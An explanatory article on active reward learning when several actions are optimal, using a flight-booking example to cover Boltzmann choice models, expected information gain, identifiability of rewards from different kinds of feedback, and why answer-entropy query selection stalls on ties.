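# Active reward learning when several actions are optimal under the true reward

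## What is active reward learning, and when are several actions optimal?

Active reward learning is a set of machine-learning methods for working out what a person wants by choosing which questions to ask. A reward function assigns a number to each action or outcome according to how much the person likes it. The learner starts with a range of candidates for the true reward function, called reward hypotheses, and gives each a probability. It asks the person a question, uses the answer to update the probabilities, and then picks the next question. Engineers have good algorithms for maximising a known reward, but few can write by hand a reward that captures a complex task, and human feedback is expensive. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) therefore aimed for the learner to act well after as few questions as possible.

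Much of the early work assumed, explicitly or implicitly, that each situation has a single best action. Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite six earlier papers that make this assumption. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from someone's behaviour.) They call problems with several optimal actions "not uncommon", and their own test problems were of this kind. In such problems, a learner can waste questions on choices that make no difference, or settle on one good action and never find the others.

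### States, actions and the optimal set

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step, an agent is in a state, such as a square on a map, and takes an action, such as moving north. The action earns a reward and leads, perhaps with some randomness, to the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner typically knows everything except the reward.

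A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there onward, and an optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the total the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally ever after:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

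Here r is the reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Regret is the value lost by acting as the learner does instead of optimally. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) also uses a one-step version called immediate regret, which is the gap in a given state between the highest Q* and the Q* of the action the learner would take.

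The optimal set of a state contains every action that reaches the highest value there:

$$\mathcal{A}^*(s) = \{\, a : Q^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') \,\}$$

Melo and Lopes compute such a set for every reward hypothesis. Two or more actions are tied when their values are exactly equal, and nearly tied when the gap is too small to matter or to detect. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a car whose only information is that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. The car could halve that range by asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1, but no human can tell those speeds apart.

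*Learning in complex action spaces without policy gradients* (2024) points out that all optimal policies share the same Q*, even when actions tie, and that varying the probabilities used to break ties produces every optimal policy. If even one state has two tied actions, there are infinitely many optimal policies, because the agent can mix the two actions in any proportion.

### Three flights

Suppose a travel assistant can book flight A, B or C for a traveller. It has two reward hypotheses. R1 gives the flights rewards (1, 1, 0), so the traveller likes A and B equally and C less. R2 gives them (1, 0, 0), so only A is good. R1 is true, but the assistant does not know this and initially gives each hypothesis a probability of one half.

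The episode ends after one decision, so Q* equals the reward. The optimal set is {A, B} under R1 and {A} under R2. Booking A has zero regret under both hypotheses. Booking B has zero regret under R1 and a regret of 1 under R2, and the assistant can't yet tell which hypothesis is true.

### Queries and the Boltzmann choice model

The assistant can find out more through three types of query. A comparison asks which option the person prefers, such as "A or B?" A demonstration request asks the person to do the task, so here the traveller makes the booking while the assistant watches. In longer tasks, a demonstration can be a stretch of behaviour, such as Bajgar and colleagues' example of driving for a while in a simulator. A reward-value query asks for a number, such as a rating of flight B from 0 to 1.

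People do not always pick what they value most, so the learner needs a model of how they answer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat comparisons and demonstrations alike as choices from a set of options. In a comparison the person sees the set. In a demonstration the set is implicit and holds everything the person could have done. The Boltzmann choice model then makes better options exponentially more likely. If the reward is R and the set of options is C, the person picks option a with probability

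$$P(a \mid R, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(a))}{\sum_{b \in C} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_R(b))}$$

The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks one of the best options. Jeon and colleagues mostly put the reward of a whole course of action into the formula and mention the Q* form as a variant, while Bajgar and colleagues use Q* and assume that the learner knows β. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula by imagining someone who settles for a result that is, on average, within some margin of the best. The Boltzmann formula gives the most spread-out choice probabilities that fit this description, and a wider margin means a lower β. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses the model to represent an agent that fails to optimise its true reward.

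This formula gives two actions of equal value equal probability at every β. Under R1, even a very reliable traveller would therefore choose A and B half the time each. A real traveller might always take A out of habit, which the formula cannot represent.

In the flight example, β is 2. The table shows the resulting choice probabilities, rounded, and the last column shows the value of each query.

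| Query | Answer | Probability under R1 | Probability under R2 | Expected information gain about the reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.090 |
| B or C? | B | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| A or C? | A | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Book one of the three | A, B, C | 0.47, 0.47, 0.06 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.085 |

After each answer, the learner updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose the assistant asks "A or B?" and the traveller picks B. The product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for R1 and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for R2, so the posterior probability of R1 is 0.25 / 0.31, or about 0.81. If the traveller picks A instead, the posterior probability of R1 is about 0.36. Bıyık and colleagues assume that each answer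 depends only on the question and the true reward, not on earlier answers, so the learner can repeat this update for any number of answers.

### What a question is worth

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For probabilities p it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

in units called nats. It is zero when one outcome is certain and ln 2, or 0.693, when two outcomes are equally likely. The assistant's uncertainty about the reward therefore starts at 0.693 nats. If the traveller picks B it drops to 0.490, and if the traveller picks A it drops only to 0.655. From where the assistant stands, B has a probability of 0.31 and A of 0.69, so the entropy it expects to be left with is 0.604. The difference, 0.090 nats, is the expected information gain of the question: the average fall in entropy about a chosen unknown, here the reward. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*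 (2026) credits the idea to Lindley in 1956 and describes it as widely adopted.

The same number comes out of a calculation on the answers:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,H(\text{answer} \mid R)\,\big]$$

H(answer), the answer entropy, measures how unpredictable the answer is to the learner, whether because the learner does not know the reward or because the person chooses noisily. The subtracted term measures how unpredictable the answer would be, on average, if the learner knew the reward, so it reflects only the noise in the person's choice. The difference is the unpredictability that comes from not knowing the reward, which is the only part an answer can reduce. For "A or B?" the answer entropy is 0.619. If the learner knew the reward was R1, the entropy would be 0.693, because the person would be equally likely to choose A or B. If it knew the reward was R2, the entropy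 would be 0.365. The average of these is 0.529, so the gain is again 0.090.

Bıyık and colleagues describe the two terms as the robot's uncertainty about the answer and the human's uncertainty when answering. A question scores high when the robot cannot predict the answer but the human can give it confidently. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, express the same idea by saying that the best question is one on which the hypotheses make confident but conflicting predictions. They also preferred this form because it is easier to compute. A reward model may have many parameters, and the entropy of a distribution over all of them is hard to compute, whereas the answer to a comparison has only two possible values.

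An acquisition function is a score that ranks possible queries, and expected information gain is one of the most common. Learners mostly apply it greedily, one question at a time, because finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general. In the flight example, "A or C?" has zero expected information gain because R1 and R2 predict the same answers to it. "A or B?" and "B or C?" score equally, at about an eighth of the 0.693 nats (one bit) that a comparison can provide at most. An exact rating of flight B would provide the full 0.693 nats in one query. Some other acquisition functions keep the answer entropy but drop the subtracted term, so their scores can be misleading when actions are tied.

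### Where ties come from

Symmetry is one reason several actions can be optimal. A robot crossing an open grid to the opposite corner can go east first or north first, and if every square carries the same penalty, the two routes are equally good. Coarse rewards also create ties. In one of Melo and Lopes's test problems, a grid of 900 squares, the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Only the number of steps to the goal then matters, so two equally short routes across an open room are equally good. Similarly, a traveller who cares only about landing before a meeting has no preference among the flights that arrive in time.

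Some actions have no effect. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave, where every action brings the same penalty. Actions are also tied in terminal states, where the task is over. These ties hold under every reward hypothesis in their grid, so the learner can know about them before asking anything. The tie between flights A and B holds under R1 but not under R2, so the assistant has to ask about it.

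Several actions can also be optimal because the person is indifferent between them. Bıyık and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a car's speed or its distance from other cars. If the person gives a feature zero weight, options that differ only in that feature are tied. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe a person as indifferent when none of their priorities favours either option, as when a runaway trolley must hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They distinguish this from conflict, where strong priorities favour different options, as when the person's mother is on one track and a thousand strangers are on the other. A person forced to choose may answer arbitrarily in both cases, but a person in conflict does not see the options as interchangeable.

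Without such structure, a small change in the rewards can break an exact tie. Bajgar and colleagues also ran tests on grids where each square's reward was drawn separately from a bell curve. On such a grid, two actions that lead to different squares almost never have exactly equal value. Their values can still be very close, and a person with a moderate β will then choose between them almost as if they were tied.

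### Three goals

Asking about B can be useful even if A is optimal under both hypotheses, because flight A may sell out. An assistant that knows the whole optimal set, including B, can then move the traveller to B, sure that nothing is lost. An assistant still at even odds between R1 and R2 would also pick B over C, but it would expect a loss of 0.5. It might therefore pay up to that much to hold a seat on A, which would be a waste of money under R1 because B is just as good.

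The environment can also change in larger ways, such as new routes or prices. Lindner and colleagues note that policies tend to transfer poorly between environments, and cite a 2000 argument by Ng and Russell that a reward function is a more robust description of what someone wants than a policy is. Sometimes researchers want to learn the reward itself and don't need a policy. Bajgar and colleagues mention research on what motivates mice in a maze and on drivers' preferences.

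A learner can therefore aim to learn the reward, one good policy, or every optimal action. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, explains that expected information gain can be defined for almost any unknown quantity, including a model's parameters or the location of a function's maximum. Each of the learner's goals has a different unknown, so a question that helps with one goal can be useless for another.

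Learning the reward is the most demanding goal. It can even be impossible, because several reward functions may fit the data equally well no matter how much data there is, which is called partial identifiability. Learning one good policy often takes much less information. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has four moves in which to collect food for someone whose tastes it does not know. Only two policies could plausibly be optimal. Both collect the cherry and miss the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn, whereas learning the whole reward would take four questions.

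How much these two goals differ depends on the problem. Bajgar and colleagues compared two acquisition functions on a ten-by-ten grid with only two starting squares. One targeted the reward, and the other targeted regret and weighted each state by how often the policy would visit it. The regret-based learner had reached zero regret by the fiftieth question, and the reward-based learner lagged behind. Without the weighting, the regret-based function did about as well as the reward-based one, so most of the advantage came from giving little weight to squares the policy would rarely reach. On a smaller grid, where the agent could start anywhere, the two goals led to similar results.

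Learning every optimal action falls between learning the reward and learning one good policy. The reward determines Q*, Q* determines the optimal set, and any action in that set gives a good policy, but none of these steps can be reversed. In the flight example, the assistant already has a good policy before it asks anything, which is to book A, but it hasn't learned every optimal action because B has only an even chance of being optimal. Finding out whether B is optimal would also reveal the reward, but only because there are just two hypotheses. Suppose we add a third, R3, with rewards (1, 1, 0.5). The optimal set is then {A, B} under both R1 and R3, so an assistant that wants the optimal set doesn't need to distinguish them, while one that wants the reward must still find out how much the traveller dislikes flight C.

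## What can answers reveal about the reward when the optimum is not unique?

Even if we know exactly how someone behaves, we can rarely determine what they want. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that there are usually a great many. The reward that is zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes every action optimal. A traveller who always books flight A may want A, or may not care which flight they take.

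Under the all-zero reward, all actions tie. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no method can reliably recognise people who are indifferent to everything without misreading some who are not. An indifferent person may do anything, including what someone with strong preferences would do. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever two actions tie, because the person may always take the same one.

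Collecting more of the same data does not help, but collecting a different kind can. With unlimited data, some kinds reveal much more about the reward than others.

### Which ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out these limits for the most common kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward and returns everything the learner would know after infinitely many observations, such as the exact probability of each choice. Two rewards belong to the same class if f returns the same thing for both. No amount of that data can separate them, so the learner can at best identify the class that contains the true reward.

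They also treat a use of the reward as a function, g. If the learner wants every optimal action, g returns the optimal sets. The ambiguity in the data is harmless when all the rewards in a class give the same result:

$$f(R') = f(R) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R)$$

In the flight example, R1 (1, 1, 0) and R3 (1, 1, 0.5) have the same optimal actions, so data that cannot distinguish them is still enough to find every optimal action. The second flight is optimal under R1 but not under R2 (1, 0, 0), so data that cannot distinguish those two rewards is enough only to find one good policy.

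Processing the data cannot remove ambiguity. If two rewards give the same Q*, no calculation that starts from Q* can separate them.

### What demonstrations settle

Skalse and colleagues call an optimal policy maximally supportive if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under R1, a traveller with such a policy books A on some trips, B on others and never C. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a policy carries exactly the same information as the set of all optimal policies. A learner that knows the traveller behaves this way can therefore infer which actions are optimal, but nothing more. The proportions make no difference, so a traveller who books B once in a hundred trips eventually reveals as much as one who books it every other time.

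Formally, a reward R′ is indistinguishable from R in this kind of data if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R. Here the reward can depend on the next state s′ as well as on the state and action. Ψ(s) is the value of the state under the new reward, so the condition requires the old optimal actions to reach that value and all others to fall short. In the flight example there is no next decision. The condition then only requires A and B to have the same reward and C to have a lower one, which (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0.5) and (7, 7, −300) all satisfy.

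Real people may not be maximally supportive. A traveller who likes A and B equally may always book A out of habit, which is optimal but hides the tie. A perfect traveller would also book A every time if R2 were true, so an assistant that allows for such habits stays at even odds between R1 and R2 however many bookings it sees. An assistant that wrongly expected the traveller to pick at random between tied flights would favour R2 by 1,024 to 1 after ten bookings of A.

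A Boltzmann demonstrator reveals more. Dividing the Boltzmann formula for one action by the formula for another and taking logarithms gives

$$Q^*(a) - Q^*(b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

A learner that knows β can therefore turn choice rates into differences in value. With β at 2, the traveller books A, B and C at rates of about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06 under R1. The equal rates for A and B show that they are tied. The traveller books A about 7.4 times as often as C, and dividing the logarithm of that ratio, which is 2, by β gives a difference in value of 1. Under R2 the rates are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the learner can easily distinguish R2 from R1 given enough bookings. Under R3 the rates are 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, so the learner can also tell how much worse C is. It couldn't learn this from a perfect traveller, who never books C.

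Two kinds of ambiguity remain. One is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero in terminal states. The bonus added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the bonuses cancel along the way and no choice changes. For the flights, this adds the same number to all three rewards. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average. If flight B lands on time half the time and late half the time, bookings reveal only its average worth, so on-time and late arrivals might be worth 1 each, or 2 and 0.

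*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits a similar result, that behaviour fixes the reward only up to shaping, to a 2002 paper by Magnac and Thesmar and to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch. Both results are for a related model, in which people maximise reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. Skalse and colleagues find that this model and the Boltzmann model leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

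In longer tasks, the learner also finds out little about the reward in places the person never goes. A Boltzmann demonstrator eventually tries everything within reach, but an optimal one may avoid large parts of the environment. Almost any reward in those parts would be consistent with the person's behavior, provided it does not make going there worthwhile.

### What comparisons settle

Comparisons work in a similar way. If a person follows the Boltzmann model and picks option a over option b with probability p, the difference in their values is

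$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The traveller picks A over C 88% of the time under R1 and 73% of the time under R3, so repeated answers can distinguish the two hypotheses. A traveller who never makes a mistake would pick A every time under both. Noisy comparisons reveal the sizes of differences because mistakes become rarer as the difference grows, while noiseless ones reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, this makes noisy answers more informative when data is unlimited.

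How much more the answers reveal depends on what the person compares. In longer tasks, the options are trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. If the person makes noisy comparisons between fragments of any length, the learner can recover the reward of every possible transition. The comparisons also fix the zero point, because one of the fragments is empty and has a total reward of zero. If the person compares only complete trajectories from a starting state, the learner cannot rule out shaping whose potential Φ is the same at every starting state, and it learns nothing about transitions that cannot be reached from a starting state.

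Doubling every reward changes no answer to a noiseless comparison, so these answers never reveal the unit of reward. For comparisons of trajectory fragments, Skalse and colleagues only bound what else is lost. The answers determine everything but the unit in some environments, but reveal only the order of single-step rewards and which are zero in others. For complete trajectories, they prove that the answers also leave shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions ambiguous, but they don't establish whether anything else is ambiguous.

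Noiseless comparisons reveal ties only if the person can answer "equal". Suppose the traveller must pick one flight each time, and picks A over B, A over C and B over C. These answers fit R1 if the traveller breaks the tie between A and B in favour of A, and they fit R2 if the traveller breaks the tie between B and C in favour of B.

Asking about gambles avoids this problem. The assistant could offer flight B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. Under R1, B is worth 1 and the coin toss 0.5, so the traveller takes B. Under R2, B is worth 0 and the traveller takes the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices between such lotteries reveal the relative sizes of differences in value, but not the unit or the zero point. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result applied to trajectories. To separate R1 from R3, the assistant needs one more outcome with a value of 0 under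 both, such as staying at home. It then offers C for certain or a one-in-four chance of A, with staying at home otherwise. Under R1, the gamble is worth 0.25 and C is worth 0, so the traveller takes the gamble. Under R3, C is worth 0.5 and the traveller takes it.

The table shows what unlimited data of each kind settles about the flights.

| Data | What it fixes | Separates R1 from R2? | Separates R1 from R3? |
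|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings by a perfect traveller who always takes A | A is among the best | No | No |
| Bookings by a perfect traveller who sometimes takes each optimal flight | The optimal set | Yes | No |
| Noiseless comparisons, with "equal" allowed | The order, including ties | Yes | No |
| Noiseless choices between gambles on the flights | Relative sizes of differences | Yes | Only with a further outcome, such as staying at home |
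| Boltzmann bookings or comparisons, with β known | All differences | Yes | Yes |

Most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment where the learner collected the data. Skalse and colleagues identify noiseless comparisons as an exception. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the learner may have to weigh a risky action against a safe one, and it cannot do that knowing only how the outcomes rank.

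Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of noisy answers depends heavily on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses a more general model, in which the log-odds of an answer are the difference in reward multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default leaning towards one option. If the learner knows neither the attention nor the default leanings, any reward can fit the comparison data. Even without default leanings, a fifty-fifty split between A and B could mean that the traveller values them equally or paid no attention to the question.

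Not knowing the noise level loses less information about the reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that comparison probabilities stay the same when all rewards and the noise are multiplied by the same number, or when a constant is added to all rewards. Comparisons therefore can't determine the scale of reward differences, but a difference of zero stays zero, so they can still reveal a tie. The paper sets the scale and zero point with two anchors, which are judgements of single responses against fixed thresholds.

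### Asking about options that are not the best

In the flight example, the assistant can distinguish R1 from R2 by asking "B or C?", even though A is optimal under both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method based on questions of this kind. The method extends inverse reward design, in which a designer writes a reward function for a training environment and the learner treats it as evidence about the true reward. The learner assumes only that the designer's function leads to good behaviour in training.

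Their example is also a flight-booking assistant. A designer would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but only thinks to write down the price and the stops. In training, the assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so the designer believes the job is done. Later, the assistant buys a cheap overnight flight. Standard inverse reward design does not solve this, because the training environment shows only that the $7 flight is best, so the designer's view of overnight flights remains unknown.

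Mindermann and colleagues instead give the designer a small set of reward functions and ask which is best. In the example, one function leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight available, but choosing the $8 flight reveals that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than $2 to the designer. A perfectly reliable designer who names the best function can give only as many different answers as there are candidates. Pairwise questions can reveal the full order, which for three candidates with no ties gives six possible results instead of three.

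The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain about the true reward. In the main tests, the learner had a million reward hypotheses and asked 20 questions. The training environment offered 100 flights, each with 20 randomly drawn features. The researchers measured regret in 100 new environments with different flights. A second set of tests used a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. A simulated designer following the Boltzmann model answered all the questions.

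A separate test compared questions with different numbers of options, using only 10,000 hypotheses and randomly chosen questions. Large sets of options did better on the first question, since a choice from many options quickly reveals roughly what is best. After as few as five questions, small sets overtook full inverse reward design, in which the designer chooses from every possible reward function. By then the learner had mostly found the best behaviour in training and needed to learn how the designer ranked other behaviours. Actively chosen questions did substantially better than random ones, and their advantage grew over time because random questions rarely addressed the little uncertainty that was left.

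These tests support asking about suboptimal options, but they used a simulated designer that answered large and small questions equally reliably. Mindermann and colleagues had not yet tested the method with people. A learner also cannot infer how much a feature matters if it never appears in the training environment.

### Changing the environment or the demonstrator

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity about which reward explains a person's behaviour into two parts. The first comes from how the reward is represented. In their setting, each state has a reward, and multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding the same constant to each changes no decision in any environment. The second comes from observing the person in too few environments, and they show that a learner can remove it by choosing new environments to observe the person in.

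In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x, and passes through square y when a shortest path allows it. Perhaps only x is rewarding and the agent happens to prefer the shortest paths that go through y, or perhaps y also carries a small reward. The agent's behaviour in that maze fits both explanations. A maze where x is far away and y is close distinguishes them, because the agent goes to y only if y has some value.

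If the learner can create any environment, it can identify the reward almost completely. It first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Then, for every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds to find the point where the agent switches. With d states and a tolerance of ε, the number of environments needed grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), because each environment can test many states at once.

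Learners usually have less freedom. Amin and Singh also tested a learner that could only add walls to a ten-by-ten maze, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner chose each new maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it could. With only one maze, the learner misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5, even in the best of 1,300 set-ups.

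*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses a simpler method, which leaves the environment unchanged and adds a known reward for the particular task. The travel assistant could offer the traveller a refund worth 0.5 on flight B. Under R1, B is now worth 1.5 and A is worth 1, so the traveller switches to B. Under R2, B is worth only 0.5, so the traveller stays with A. Neither hypothesis now has a tie for the best flight, so the traveller's habits no longer affect the choice.

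The assistant can halve its uncertainty about the difference between A and B with each booking if it raises or lowers the refund after each one. If the difference is known to be between 0 and 1, ten bookings narrow that range to a width of about 0.001. If the flights are exactly tied, the traveller takes B for any refund, however small. The assistant can then show that the difference is below any tolerance it chooses, but never that it is exactly zero.

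A learner that cannot choose its tasks may never identify the reward, but it may not need to. Amin and colleagues note that when the same task keeps coming up, the learner can just copy the first demonstration. Their algorithm handles tasks that arrive in any order, and the person steps in only when the learner makes a serious mistake. For a reward with d parameters, the number of these mistakes grows at most in proportion to d² log(d/ε), and no algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε).

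Observing several people can also help if they share the same reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the learner knows an upper limit on how much value each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within their limit. Suppose one perfect traveller always books A and another with the same tastes always books B. The first traveller's choice shows that A is at least as good as B, and the second's shows the reverse, so the two flights must be tied. Even if the second traveller were imperfect, knowing that they lose less than 1 by booking B would be enough to rule out R2.

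Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under the learned reward. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fits a single reward to all the demonstrations barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. In practice, the learner may not know the limits on each demonstrator's losses and then has to guess them.

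A new environment can also make a previously harmless ambiguity matter. Suppose flight B used to be on time half the time and is now always late. Earlier bookings revealed only its average value, so a late arrival could be worth 1, 0 or −100, with the value of an on-time arrival making up the difference. Flight B might have tied with A under the old timetable and be far worse under the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities have changed, then for any average value we choose, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment.

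Their result covers optimal and Boltzmann demonstrations and any other data that a learner could compute from Q*. It does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, because there is then no reward to move between outcomes. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories also avoid the problem, because the person compares the outcomes directly, such as an on-time and a late arrival. But they give no information about outcomes that were impossible in the old environment.

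### Acting on an ambiguous reward

When the learner can't ask any more questions, many methods pick one of the rewards that fit the data, and their rules can pick a reward with no tie even when the true reward has one. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. If the traveller has always booked A, this rule prefers R2, where A beats the next-best flight by 1, to R1, where A ties with another flight.

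Averaging over all the rewards that fit can have the same effect. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, derived a simple formula for such an average, designed to favour no policy in advance. When a perfect demonstrator always takes the same action in a state, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. For a traveller who always books A, the average is (1, 0, 0), which is R2. Maximising it leads to optimal behaviour as long as A is available. If A sells out, it gives B and C the same reward, although under R1 the traveller much prefers B.

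The tie remains if the traveller follows the Boltzmann model. Their formula gives each action the logarithm of the ratio between its choice rate and the highest choice rate. Under R1 the result is (0, 0, −2), which is R1 with a different unit and zero point.

A more cautious option is to prepare for the worst reward that still fits. The condition set by Skalse and colleagues is all or nothing: either every reward in a class gives the same result or the data is inadequate. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead measure how much the ambiguity could cost. If F is the set of rewards that fit and L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r, the learner chooses

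$$x^* = \arg\min_x \max_{r \in F} L(r, x)$$

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data is for that purpose. If this loss is too high, the learner should ask for more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

They developed an algorithm for one such problem, estimating how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the data and returns the midpoint. In their example, a simulated person assigned values to three kinds of object on a road, and the true difference between two ways of driving was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fit the data could have given a worst-case error as high as 1.64. Because the range included both positive and negative values,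 the feedback did not determine which way of driving the person preferred.

The travel assistant's choice is simpler if A sells out and only B and C remain. B is worth 1 more than C under R1 and the same as C under R2, so the robust estimate of the difference is 0.5, with a worst-case error of 0.5. The assistant can still book B safely, because C is not better under either reward.

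## Why does asking where answers are least predictable fail when actions are tied?

A learner that always asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict may never ask the questions that would reveal which actions are best. An answer can be hard to predict because the learner does not know what the person wants, or because the person is indifferent between the options and picks one at random. Asking questions can reduce only the first kind of unpredictability, so the learner can keep asking about options between which the person is indifferent.

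Answer entropy includes both uncertainty about the reward and randomness in the choice itself, while expected information gain subtracts the randomness. In the Boltzmann choice model, the amount subtracted is largest when all the options are tied under every reward hypothesis. Each option is then equally likely whatever the reward is, so the information gain is zero.

Suppose the traveller is planning two trips. For the outbound trip, the assistant already knows that flights A, B and C are equally good. The return trip has two flights, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the assistant has no idea which is which. If it asks the traveller to book the outbound trip, each flight has a probability of one third, so the answer entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, but the information gain about the reward is zero. If it asks about the return trip, the answer entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the most that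 two options allow. The information gain is then 0.33 nats when β is 2 and 0.65 nats when β is 5. A rule that picks the question with the highest answer entropy asks about the outbound trip at every β.

### Why the learner does not move on

The outbound booking leaves the assistant's beliefs unchanged, so the same question scores 1.10 nats every time. Wasting one question would do little harm, but the assistant keeps asking this one and never asks about the return trip.

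Two tied flights are enough to cause this. If the outbound trip offered only A and B, both trips would score 0.69 nats, and the assistant might ask about the return trip first. With β at 2, the traveller's answer would raise the probability that the chosen flight is the better one to 0.88, and the answer entropy of a second question about the return trip would drop to 0.51 nats. The outbound trip would still score 0.69, so the assistant would ask about it from then on. It would still have a 12% chance of booking the wrong return flight, even though a second question about that trip would be expected to provide 0.15 nats of information.

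In these examples the assistant knew about the tie from the start, but the rule also fails when the assistant discovers a tie as it learns. In the main example, A and B are tied under R1 (1, 1, 0), and B and C are tied under R2 (1, 0, 0). The table gives the scores, in nats, of the two useful comparisons as the assistant becomes surer of R1, with β = 2.

| Probability of R1 | "A or B?": answer entropy | "A or B?": information gain | "B or C?": answer entropy | "B or C?": information gain |
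|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.619 | 0.090 | 0.619 | 0.090 |
| 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.030 | 0.435 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.003 | 0.373 | 0.004 |
| 1.00 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.365 | 0 |

As the assistant becomes certain that A and B are tied, the answer entropy of "A or B?" rises to its maximum while its information gain falls to zero. If the evidence pointed to R2 instead, the rule would favour "B or C?". Either way, the rule asks about the pair that is more likely to be tied, which is the less informative question.

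### When answer entropy is a good guide

Answer entropy works well if every question is equally noisy. *Bayesian Active Clustering with Oracle Noise* (2026) shows this for a learner that sorts items into groups by asking whether two items belong together. Suppose answers are wrong with probability ε, and the learner thinks the two items belong together with probability ρ. If H_b(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes", the information gain is

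$$I = H_b\big(\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\rho\big) - H_b(\varepsilon)$$

When ε is the same for every pair, information gain is answer entropy minus a constant, so the two rank the questions identically. The paper notes that people may in practice make more mistakes on ambiguous pairs, in which case the rankings can differ. At ε = ½, the gain is zero however unsure the learner is.

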